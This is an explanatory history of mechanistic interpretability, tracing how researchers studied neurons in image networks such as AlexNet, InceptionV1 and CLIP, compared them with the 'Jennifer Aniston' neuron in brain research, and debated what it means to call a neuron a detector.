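# The history of mechanistic interpretability, from neurons in image models to language models

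## Neural networks and the problem of reading them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic training procedure adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the network does well on a collection of examples. Engineers can therefore read every number in a finished network and still be unable to explain why it recognizes a dog or completes a sentence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

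The field developed through the study of networks that classify photographs. Researchers later applied its methods to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. The two kinds differ in design, but both consist largely of small units called neurons.

### Neurons, weights and layers

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, lecture notes from a Stanford course, illustrates this with a neuron with weights of 1, 0 and −1 and a bias of zero.

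Suppose the three inputs are brightness values of 9, 5 and 2 from three neighboring pixels. The weighted sum is 9×1 + 5×0 + 2×(−1) = 7. If the order is reversed to 2, 5 and 9, the sum is −7. Most image networks then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), written max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So the neuron outputs 7 in the first case and 0 in the second. It also outputs 0 for three equally bright pixels.

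A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. This neuron has a high activation where the left side is brighter than the right, which makes it a crude detector for one kind of edge. An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and an input with a negative weight inhibits it.

Neurons that operate in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function between them, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

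### How an image network works

A color image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, so a neuron that took them all as input would need 120,000 weights. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, avoid this in two ways. Each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position. The reason for reusing the weights, according to the Stanford notes, is that an edge worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in the others too.

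Suppose the three-weight neuron from earlier slides along a row of six pixels with brightness 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2. It fits in four places, and its activations there are 0, 7, 7 and 0. These activations form a small map of where the edge lies. For a photograph, the map has two dimensions, and a layer produces one map for each of its neurons.

People therefore count neurons in two ways. CS231n treats every position as a separate neuron, so the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the main image recognition contest in 2012, has 290,400 neurons. Those neurons share 96 sets of weights. Researchers who study the insides of image networks usually count each set as one neuron, with one activation per position.

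Neurons in later layers respond to larger patches of the image, because each of their inputs summarizes a patch. The part of the image that can affect a neuron's activation is called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the size of the receptive field for the general case. If each neuron spans three positions in the layer below and neighboring neurons are one position apart, the receptive field is three pixels wide after one layer, five after two and seven after three. Real networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes the receptive field grow much faster. A neuron near the input can only respond to something like an edge or a patch of color, while a deeper neuron's receptive field is large enough to contain a wheel or a whole head.

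### ImageNet and InceptionV1

What an image network learns depends on the categories it has to tell apart, and for most of the networks in this history those categories came from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 labeled images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. The yearly contest built on this collection used 1,000 of the categories and more than a million images. A disproportionate number of the categories are dog breeds, and a network has to separate the Siberian husky from the Eskimo dog, so researchers unsurprisingly often find neurons that respond to fur, snouts and ears.

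The network that won the 2014 classification contest, now usually called InceptionV1, became the main network that early mechanistic interpretability researchers studied. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) named their contest version GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image, has 22 layers with weights, uses ReLU throughout, and outputs 1,000 scores, one per category. The paper's weight counts for each stage add up to about 6.8 million.

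Most of the network consists of nine blocks. Each block runs several sets of neurons in parallel, some on single positions and others on patches three or five positions wide, and lays their outputs side by side. Interpretability researchers call these blocks mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b, and treat each one as a layer. A label such as 4b:409 means neuron 409 in mixed4b. Mixed3b has 480 neurons on a grid of 28 by 28 positions. Mixed4c, about halfway through the network, has 512 neurons on a grid of 14 by 14, so one photograph produces 100,352 activations in that layer alone.

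*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses activations from a million ImageNet pictures to give a rough idea of what the layers respond to. The layer mixed3b responds mostly to textures and simple patterns. By mixed4c, the network responds to recognizable things that many categories share, such as eyes, leaves and water. In mixed5b, the last of the blocks, the patterns come close to the categories themselves. For instance, sand and water are separate in mixed4c but seem to combine in mixed5b, where the combination counts toward the category "sandbar."

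InceptionV1 is small enough that people could hope to go through all of it. The online journal Distill put its size at "around 10,000 unique neurons," a number that "a group effort could attack." In 2020, Chris Olah, who led much of that effort, said in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that his team at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of the neurons "quite well." That was the team's own judgment, and there was no agreed test for whether someone understood a neuron.

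### Directions

Sometimes a combination of neurons is more useful to look at than a single one. The edge neuron described earlier responds when the left side is brighter. A second neuron with the weights reversed, −1, 0 and 1, responds when the right side is brighter. Neither detects both kinds of edge, but the sum of their activations does.

Such a combination is called a direction, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines as "a linear combination of neurons in a layer." To compute it, one multiplies each neuron's activation by a chosen weight and adds the results. The name comes from geometry. The 512 activations at one position in mixed4c are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a choice of 512 weights is an arrow in that space. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

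Researchers use the word "feature" for any property of the input that a network represents, whether by a neuron or by some other direction. A network's design doesn't guarantee that its features line up with its neurons, and much of the field's later history concerns whether they do. If they do, researchers can study the network one neuron at a time; otherwise, they first have to find the right directions among infinitely many.

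### Language models

A language model predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so the name "Dursley" might become "D," "urs" and "ley." The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, the program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it in a form that suits the study of its parts. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then computes something from these lists and adds the result back in. The running total for a token is its residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical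 Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step for one layer as

h(new) = h(old) + a + f

where h is the token's list of numbers, a is the contribution of the attention heads and f is the contribution of the layer's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

An attention head moves information from one token to another. For each token, it assigns shares that add up to 1 to that token and the ones before it. It then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their shares and adds the result to the current token's list. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "A scared, winged creature" as an example. The model predicts the next word from the list for "creature," but that token alone contains no information about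 fear or wings. If a head gives a large share to "scared," it adds information about fear to the list for "creature," which can make a verb like "fled" more probable.

In each layer, the neurons come after the attention heads, in a part called the MLP or feed-forward layer. Like neurons in an image network, each computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple nonlinear rule, though not always ReLU. The model applies the same neurons to every token separately, much as InceptionV1 applies its neurons to every patch. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the residual stream. GPT-3, the large OpenAI model of 2020, has 96 layers.

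A method for studying neurons in image models can also be tried on the neurons in a transformer. It does not carry over as directly to attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1.

### Explaining one answer and explaining a part

In the mid-2010s, interpreting an image network mostly meant asking why it gave a particular answer for a particular picture. The usual tool was the saliency map, a picture that marks which input pixels most affected the output. Barez and colleagues trace the discussion of these maps through papers from 2014 to 2018.

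In its simplest form, a saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the score for "car" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program uses calculus to compute this for all pixels in one pass back through the network, then colors each pixel according to the size of its effect.

For the three-pixel neuron with input 9, 5, 2, the map marks the two outer pixels equally and leaves the middle one blank, because a small change in either outer pixel changes the output and a change in the middle one does not. For the input 2, 5, 9, the entire map is blank because the weighted sum is so far below zero that no small change can raise it above zero. Both maps are correct, but each describes only one input, whereas a description of the neuron itself ("active when the left pixel is brighter than the right") covers every input.

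Getting from the maps to the description is easy with one neuron but hard in a network with thousands. A map of a car photograph may show that the pixels around the wheels mattered, but it doesn't show whether any neuron responds to wheels as such, or what the network would do with a wheel on its own. Rai and colleagues describe saliency methods as using only inputs and outputs, unlike mechanistic work. That is slightly too strong for the maps that rely on calculus, since the calculation runs through every layer, although the finished map shows nothing about those layers.

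Olah's group argued for studying the parts of a network because claims about parts are easier to prove wrong. They pointed out that anyone who understands a small part should be able to predict what happens when its weights are changed. They also conceded that claims about small parts are much narrower than claims about what the whole model does. A doctor who wants to know whether a classifier relied on the tumor or on a label in the corner of the scan may well be better off with a saliency map than with an explanation of a single neuron.

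Even then, interpretability included more than saliency. Barez and colleagues also list a 2014 study that visualized what AlexNet's layers responded to, and work from 2015 and 2016 that found individual neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

### The usual short history

Many readers first meet this history in a few paragraphs of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei divides the history into two periods. From 2014 to 2020, the field studied image models and found neurons that stood for things people recognize, such as cars and wheels, along with some of the connections between those neurons. He and Olah then left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where in 2021 their team developed the mathematics and software to do the same for language models. The team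 found that most neurons in these models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, and eventually turned to combinations of neurons instead.

Amodei writes as a participant and acknowledges that his views are "inevitably colored by what I saw personally at Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic." He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he says in the same essay that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a business advantage. In a footnote, he grants that attempts to understand why a network behaves as it does are nearly as old as neural networks, and he credits Olah more narrowly with seriously pursuing "a comprehensive effort to understand everything they do."

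The division into periods describes that effort reasonably well, but it omits much of the broader history of looking inside networks, especially language models. Barez and colleagues go back to the 1980s and early 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton described neurons that encoded interpretable features and Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. On their timeline, one influential group took up language in 2021, about six years after other researchers had begun identifying individual neurons in text models.

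## The Jennifer Aniston neuron and its counterpart in image models

In his short history, Amodei compares the neurons that researchers found in image models with the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron from brain research. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a cell in an epilepsy patient's brain that responded to seven photographs of the actress and to none of 80 other pictures. The finding reopened an old dispute about whether a single brain cell can stand for a single person or thing, though the team that found the cell thought this one probably didn't.

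### One cell, one concept

Brain cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and neuroscientists measure a cell's response by counting them. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to a line at a particular angle in a particular place, much like the edge-detecting neurons in an image network. They proposed that these cells feed into others that respond to more complicated patterns. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, describes their scheme as a series of stages in which cells become more selective about shape and less sensitive to where the shape appears in the visual field. Hubel and Wiesel didn't claim to know how far this progression continues.

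In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski suggested that the highest stages of perceptual processing contain single cells for the things people perceive, such as faces, hands and places. Such cells became known as "grandmother cells" after a made-up story that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a brain surgeon removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother, before moving on to cells for grandmothers. After losing his mother cells, the patient still remembers meals she made but not who cooked them.

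Gross defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing. Many such cells may represent the same grandmother, so losing one or two would do little harm. In the opposing view, usually called distributed or population coding, no cell is specific to her. One cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies her.

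Horace Barlow took a position between the two in 1972. In *Single Units and Sensation*, he proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, made up of five dogmas. Three of them were that the senses represent the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible, that perceiving something corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern about as complex as what a single word describes, and that faster firing in such a neuron means greater certainty that its pattern is present. Barlow thought a small group of cells could represent everything about a grandmother, but a single cell could not. Neuroscientists now call this sparse coding, in which only a small fraction of cells respond to any one thing and each cell responds to only a small fraction of things.

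These positions are easy to confuse because they all predict selective cells. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery of edge detectors doesn't favor any of them, because it doesn't show whether a single cell can represent a particular person. When Gross and his colleagues found cells in monkeys that responded to faces, many people took them for grandmother cells. But even the most selective of these cells usually responded to several other faces too, though more weakly.

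### The 2005 recordings

The human evidence came from patients with severe epilepsy that drugs didn't control. Before operating on such patients, doctors may implant electrodes for a week or more to find where the seizures start. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) worked with eight of these patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes recorded spikes from cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Doctors chose where to place the electrodes solely on medical grounds.

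Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers had chosen after an interview. The team quickly worked out which pictures had produced a response. In a later session, they showed three to eight views of the person or thing in each of those pictures, chosen to look as different as possible. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in mixed order, and the patient pressed a key each time to report whether it contained a face.

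In 21 of these later sessions, the team recorded 993 "units," of which 343 were single cells and 650 were mixed signals from several cells that the software could not separate. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level and it produced at least two spikes. By that standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to fewer than 3 percent of the pictures.

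The researchers then tested for what they called invariance, meaning that a unit responds to a person or thing across very different pictures. They measured how well a unit's spike counts separated, for example, the Aniston pictures from the rest. Suppose we label every picture that draws at least two spikes "Aniston." Correct labels are hits, incorrect ones are false alarms, and a lower threshold produces more of both. Plotting hits against false alarms for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it is about 0.5 if the spike counts don't distinguish the two groups and 1 if they separate them perfectly. The team repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures and called a unit invariant only if its original area was larger than all 99 random ones.

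Of the 51 units that passed, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. The Aniston cell scored 1.00. It was nearly silent at rest and fired about five spikes for pictures of Aniston alone, but did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient scored 0.99 for Halle Berry. It responded to photographs of her, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other images of Catwoman. One mixed signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which look somewhat alike. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response fitted the patient's belief.

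The team tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight units responded to both an individual and that individual's name. The numbers also don't measure how common invariant cells are in the brain, because the second session used only pictured subjects that had already produced a response or had come closest to one.

### Why the discoverers rejected the grandmother cell

Quian Quiroga's team gave three reasons in the original paper for not concluding that one cell codes for one person. Some of the units responded to more than one individual. When the researchers tested the Aniston cell again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The sessions were also short, so the team could test only a tiny fraction of the things a person can recognize. Finally, if each cell responded to only one thing, the researchers should hardly ever have found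 a picture that set one off.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned that reason into a calculation, using a larger set of 1,425 units from 34 sessions. A typical session had about 42 units and 88 pictures. Suppose that people recognize 10,000 different things, the low end of the range the paper uses, and that each cell responds to exactly one of them. The expected number of responses in a session is then

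42 × 88 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.4

In an average session, about eight units responded to something and about 16 pictures produced a response, whereas most sessions would have been expected to produce none.

Waydo and colleagues estimated from the data that a cell responds to around 0.5 percent of all the things a person can recognize, which would be between 50 and 150 things. With about a billion neurons in the region, about five million cells would respond to any one thing. The model predicted the number of effective pictures well (17.9 against 16.4), but it predicted about twice as many responsive units as the team observed. Familiar faces may also produce more responses than unfamiliar ones, which would make the estimate too high. Zimmer (2009), in the magazine *Discover*, reported lower figures from Quian Quiroga's group, of about a million cells per image and a few dozen images per cell, but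 these are also far from one cell per thing.

The team restated its position in 2008 in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*. They gave several arguments that the cells are unlikely to be grandmother cells, even though they are so selective and abstract that one could in principle regard them that way.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, disagreed. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he challenged the common assumption that the brain codes words and objects in a distributed way. He later complained, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, that critics kept refuting a theory nobody had held. In his version, a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category, such as a well-known person, and may respond more weakly to similar ones. The observer recognizes the category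 when the neuron's firing passes some threshold. The theory therefore allows a neuron to respond weakly to a second actress. It is also compatible with the brain having too few neurons for every possible sight, because it requires a neuron for tulips, not for each tulip on a particular table.

This reply weakens the calculation more than it may seem to. Waydo and colleagues treated every cell as either responding or not responding, so their estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell can't distinguish a cell that responds equally to dozens of things from one that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to many others. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same cell with thousands of things and compare the strength of its responses, which isn't possible in a half-hour session at a patient's bedside. Still, the three original reasons make the strict version of the theory very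 hard to believe, and Bowers himself counted only "a few oddballs" who took even the milder version seriously. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, observes that neuroscientists have mostly forgotten the grandmother cell without disproving it.

### Spider-Man in CLIP

In March 2021, a team at OpenAI reported that some neurons in CLIP, an image model the company had announced two months earlier, behaved much like the Halle Berry cell. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Training uses pictures from the internet with their captions, and adjusts both networks so that each picture matches its own caption better than other captions. ImageNet categories mostly concern what an object looks like, but a caption may mention a celebrity, a holiday or a mood, so a network can match captions better if it represents what a picture is about.

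In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image side of several CLIP models, mainly the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized one. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron, found the existing pictures that activated it most, and tested it with pictures of English words. Neuron 244 responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider." The paper compares these responses to those of the Halle Berry cell, which covered the same three formats. The team called such neurons multimodal, although this side of CLIP receives only images, including images of words.

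The match between the human and CLIP neurons is imperfect. The Halle Berry cell ignored other versions of Catwoman, whereas CLIP's neuron 244 also responded to actual spiders. The team found no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but did find one for *Friends* that responded to her. CLIP also doesn't have a separate neuron for everyone it can recognize. Goh and colleagues write that combinations of neurons represent the vast majority of people. A neuron that responds most strongly to Donald Trump, for example, responds more weakly to Mike Pence and helps represent him too. OpenAI adds in its summary that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction in CLIP's activations or in some more complicated pattern.

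The team sampled 50 neurons from this layer and judged 76 percent interpretable. Another 18 percent were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6 percent.

Goh and colleagues declined to call any of these grandmother neurons, because the neurons also respond to things associated with their main subject. That alone would not rule them out under Bowers's definition. The team instead compared the neurons to topics, meaning loose collections of things that tend to come up together.

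### Fooling the classifier with written words

If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name on a different object might make the model misclassify that object. The team tested this by sticking handwritten labels on household objects, and the labels often changed the classification. They called this a typographic attack.

To measure it, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and printed a word in the same eight places on each. A simple classifier, trained on CLIP's activations, chose among the ImageNet categories. In one example, its top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua," at 17.5 percent. With "pizza" printed across the picture, the classifier gave "pizza" 83.7 percent and "Chihuahua" 1.5 percent.

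The team found some of the attack words by studying neurons. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so the team printed dollar signs on the photographs, and the classifier labeled 36.4 percent of them "piggy bank." The word "trash," found the same way, led the classifier to choose "waste container" 95.4 percent of the time. This is better evidence than a gallery of matching pictures, because the researchers used what they had seen in a neuron to predict a mistake by the whole system. It isn't conclusive about that neuron's role, since a printed word affects many neurons at once. The team also found several successful words, including "pizza," by trying out category names.

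### How far the comparison goes

In both the brain and image models, a single neuron can respond to a photograph, a drawing and a written word for the same subject, and often to related subjects as well. Researchers in both fields also concluded that most people and things have no neuron that responds only to them.

Researchers can check far more in an image model than in a brain. The 2005 study sampled 993 units from a region of about a billion cells, and even close to an electrode most cells go unnoticed because they stay silent. In CLIP, the team could read all of the layer's neurons, about 2,560, for as many images as it liked. For the Trump neuron, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. More than 90 percent of the images that produced the strongest activations had to do with Trump, while weaker activations often came from his associates.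 The dispute over grandmother cells lacked this kind of comparison between strong and weak responses. As the article acknowledges, such a test shows what strong activations mean, but not how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

Researchers can also change an artificial neuron and see what happens. Goh and colleagues worked out which image neurons should count toward phrases such as "I feel bored." They then gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the most important neuron for each emotion, and confirmed that the score for the matching word went up. The brain study did not alter the cell's activity, so it showed that the cell fired when Aniston appeared, but not that the patient needed it to recognize her.

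There is reason to doubt that the patient used the Jennifer Aniston neuron, a cell in the medial temporal lobe, to recognize her. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost this region on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. They suggest that such cells help turn what a person sees into lasting memories. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, likewise argue that the cells carry little information about sensory detail, which would fit a role in memory. The neurons in CLIP, by contrast, help match pictures to captions. Similar responses are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of neuron do the same job.

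The dates also fit the usual story poorly. Amodei mentions the Aniston neuron when describing 2014 to 2020 and adds that "we found neurons much like those in AI models," but the closest match appeared in March 2021, in a model trained on captions. Goh and colleagues contrast that model with InceptionV1, the main network of the earlier period, whose neuron 483 responds to photographs of people's faces in general but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. They say earlier models may contain multimodal neurons that nobody has noticed, but the neurons that researchers had described in InceptionV1 by 2020 responded to what things look like, such as the shape of a wheel or the curve of an edge.

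## How a neuron came to be called a wheel detector

Calling a neuron a wheel detector means claiming that it activates strongly when a picture contains a wheel and not otherwise. But the neuron may also respond to plates and clock faces, or fail to respond to most wheels. Even a neuron that tracks wheels perfectly may have no effect on whether the network classifies a picture as a car. Researchers tested these possibilities between 2011 and 2020, often on AlexNet, and disagreed about how much evidence they needed to call a neuron a detector.

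### Looking at the strongest responses

In a famous early example from Google, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabeled still frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Inspired by the grandmother cell, they tested how well each neuron detected faces in a set of 37,000 images, 13,026 of which were faces.

The best neuron correctly sorted 81.7 percent of the images by whether they showed a face. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 percent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74 percent. When the team retrained the network without pictures of faces, the best neuron scored only 72.5 percent, so the original network had apparently learned to recognize faces from the videos. The original network also responded to human bodies and cat faces, and people remember it for its "cat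 neuron."

The team also looked at the test images that activated the neuron most, which were faces. This is the simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to, but it can mislead because a photograph contains many things at once. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives an example from a network much like AlexNet. The nine image patches that most activated one neuron seemed to have little in common until the researchers worked out which pixels were responsible and found that the neuron was responding to the grass in the background.

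They found this with deconvolution, a method that traces an activation back to the image. The program keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse, one layer at a time. It applies the same weights backwards and turns negative values into zero. Many image networks shrink their maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small block, so the program records the positions of these activations and uses them to put values back in the right places. The result is a faint, partial version of the original photograph that shows the pattern that caused the activation.

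Zeiler and Fergus also moved a gray square across a photograph, covering one part at a time, and recorded what changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the neuron with the strongest response became less active and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball," because the picture also contained a ball. But in a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the last convolutional layer was to lettering on the car, while the network's answer depended most on the wheel. The neuron that responds most strongly to a picture therefore isn't always the one that matters most for the answer.

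### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network with AlexNet's design that had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Nobody had labeled the objects in the photographs, so neurons that responded to particular objects would be more surprising here than neurons that responded to dogs in a network trained to label pictures of dogs.

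To find which part of a picture affected a neuron, the team made about 5,000 copies of the picture, each with a small patch covered in a different place, and measured how much the neuron's activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, the region that affected a neuron was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the receptive field was 195 pixels wide. The team then showed online workers these regions from the 60 images that activated each neuron most. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. A neuron's precision is the share of images that did fit. If 50 of the 60 images show lamps, for example, the precision is 83 percent.

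About 60 percent of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75 percent. In the last convolutional layer, the team found 15 neurons for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Each of the six lamp neurons responded most strongly to a different type of lamp. But 115 of that layer's 256 neurons did not detect objects.

The number of neurons that detected an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguished one scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This suggests that the network learned to detect objects because they helped it recognize scenes. Precision describes only a neuron's 60 strongest responses, so, as with CLIP's Trump neuron, it doesn't show how many examples the neuron misses.

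### Network Dissection

Asking people to inspect every neuron is slow, and it lets them choose a description after they have seen the pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the open question with a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, ranging from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. They assembled a collection of images in which most of these concepts have labels for individual pixels. For one neuron, the method works as follows:

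1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
4. For each concept, compare the mask with the pixels that carry that label and compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either.
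5. Give the neuron the label with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

Suppose that the whole collection contains 100,000 pixels. The neuron's mask covers 500 of them, wheels cover 1,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. Then 500 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,300 pixels belong to at least one, and

IoU = 200 / 1,300 ≈ 0.15

This is well above the cutoff, so the neuron counts as a wheel detector unless another concept scores higher. An overlap of 58 pixels would have been enough, even though 88 percent of the mask would then lie outside any wheel. A randomly placed mask would overlap with the wheels by only about five pixels, so the cutoff rules out chance matches but allows very loose ones.

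A low IoU can also understate how well a neuron detects something, because the score depends on how closely the mask follows the object's outline. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an airplane neuron in VGG-16, a larger network that was also trained only to classify scenes. The neuron's IoU was 0.09, measured with a slightly different version of the method in which a second network labeled the pixels. Yet its highest activation in each picture separated ImageNet's two airplane categories from all the others with 85.6 percent accuracy, when airplanes and non-airplanes were given equal weight.

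The method can only find concepts on its list, and people don't always agree with its labels. For one neuron, human raters wrote "windows," while the program chose "chequered." In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71 percent of the program's labels for interpretable neurons, compared with 91 percent of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the program's labels.

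*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, breaks down the interpretable neurons by type. In the first layer, 55 of the 57 responded to colors or textures. In the last convolutional layer, 114 of the 194 responded to objects and 16 to parts of objects.

### How well the detectors detect

When researchers tested neurons as detectors of object parts, some detected wheels unusually well. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) scored the neurons of an AlexNet used to locate objects on 105 parts, such as wheels, ears and tails. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a neuron finds most examples of a part and seldom responds to anything else. The best neuron for bicycle wheels scored 60, while the best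 neuron for bicycle saddles in the last convolutional layer scored 2.1. Some neurons detected the wheels of both cars and bicycles, as a wheel detector should.

The researchers deliberately made the test easy. They corrected the position and size of each detection, allowed combinations of neurons, and counted a part as detected if the best combination in the last convolutional layer scored above 30. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. They also showed the network only the inside of the relevant object, so the bicycle-wheel score doesn't show whether the neuron would respond to a plate or a clock.

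Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that the word "detector" was usually unjustified. The team included Jeffrey Bowers, the psychologist who had defended grandmother cells. Their main example was an AlexNet neuron. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 percent by the 2014 standard. But those 59 were only about 5 percent of the team's 1,241 monarch photographs, and 72 of the others did not activate the neuron at all. With an activation threshold low enough to include most of the monarchs, the great majority of images above it showed something else.

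That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one in 580 of the images showed a monarch. A neuron that responded to every monarch and to 5 percent of the other pictures would still produce about 36,000 false alarms. The missed monarchs are a stronger objection, because rarity doesn't explain why the neuron failed to respond to them.

Gale and colleagues also examined the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks, including InceptionV1, and none reached 75 percent precision. Their version of precision was stricter than the original because ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a street scene with a bus in it may count as a mistake, whereas the workers in 2014 judged what was in the highlighted region. The team acknowledged that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is partly a question of terminology. "Wheel detector"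 usually meant that a neuron's strongest responses were to wheels, and much less often that the neuron responded to most wheels and little else.

### Are neurons better than random directions?

A neuron whose top images all show wheels may be no more meaningful than a random direction in the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions by finding the images that produced the highest values for each. They did this with handwritten digits and with AlexNet. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. For one random direction, for instance, the top images were digits with a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

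The evidence for this was a set of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. Network Dissection, a paper by Bau and colleagues, used a count instead. They rotated the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, which means they replaced them with 256 new combinations of those neurons that together carry exactly the same information.

With two neurons, the idea is easy to follow. Suppose that w is the activation of a wheel neuron and g that of a grass neuron. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

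x = (w + g)/√2 and y = (g − w)/√2

A later layer can recover w as (x − y)/√2, so the network can give the same answers as before. But x is now high for both wheels and grass, so it no longer detects either one.

The rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If random directions were as interpretable as neurons, the rotation would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. Szegedy's team probably reached a different conclusion because a handful of top images nearly always share something if the observer can decide afterward what it is. Network Dissection avoids this problem by fixing the list of concepts in advance.

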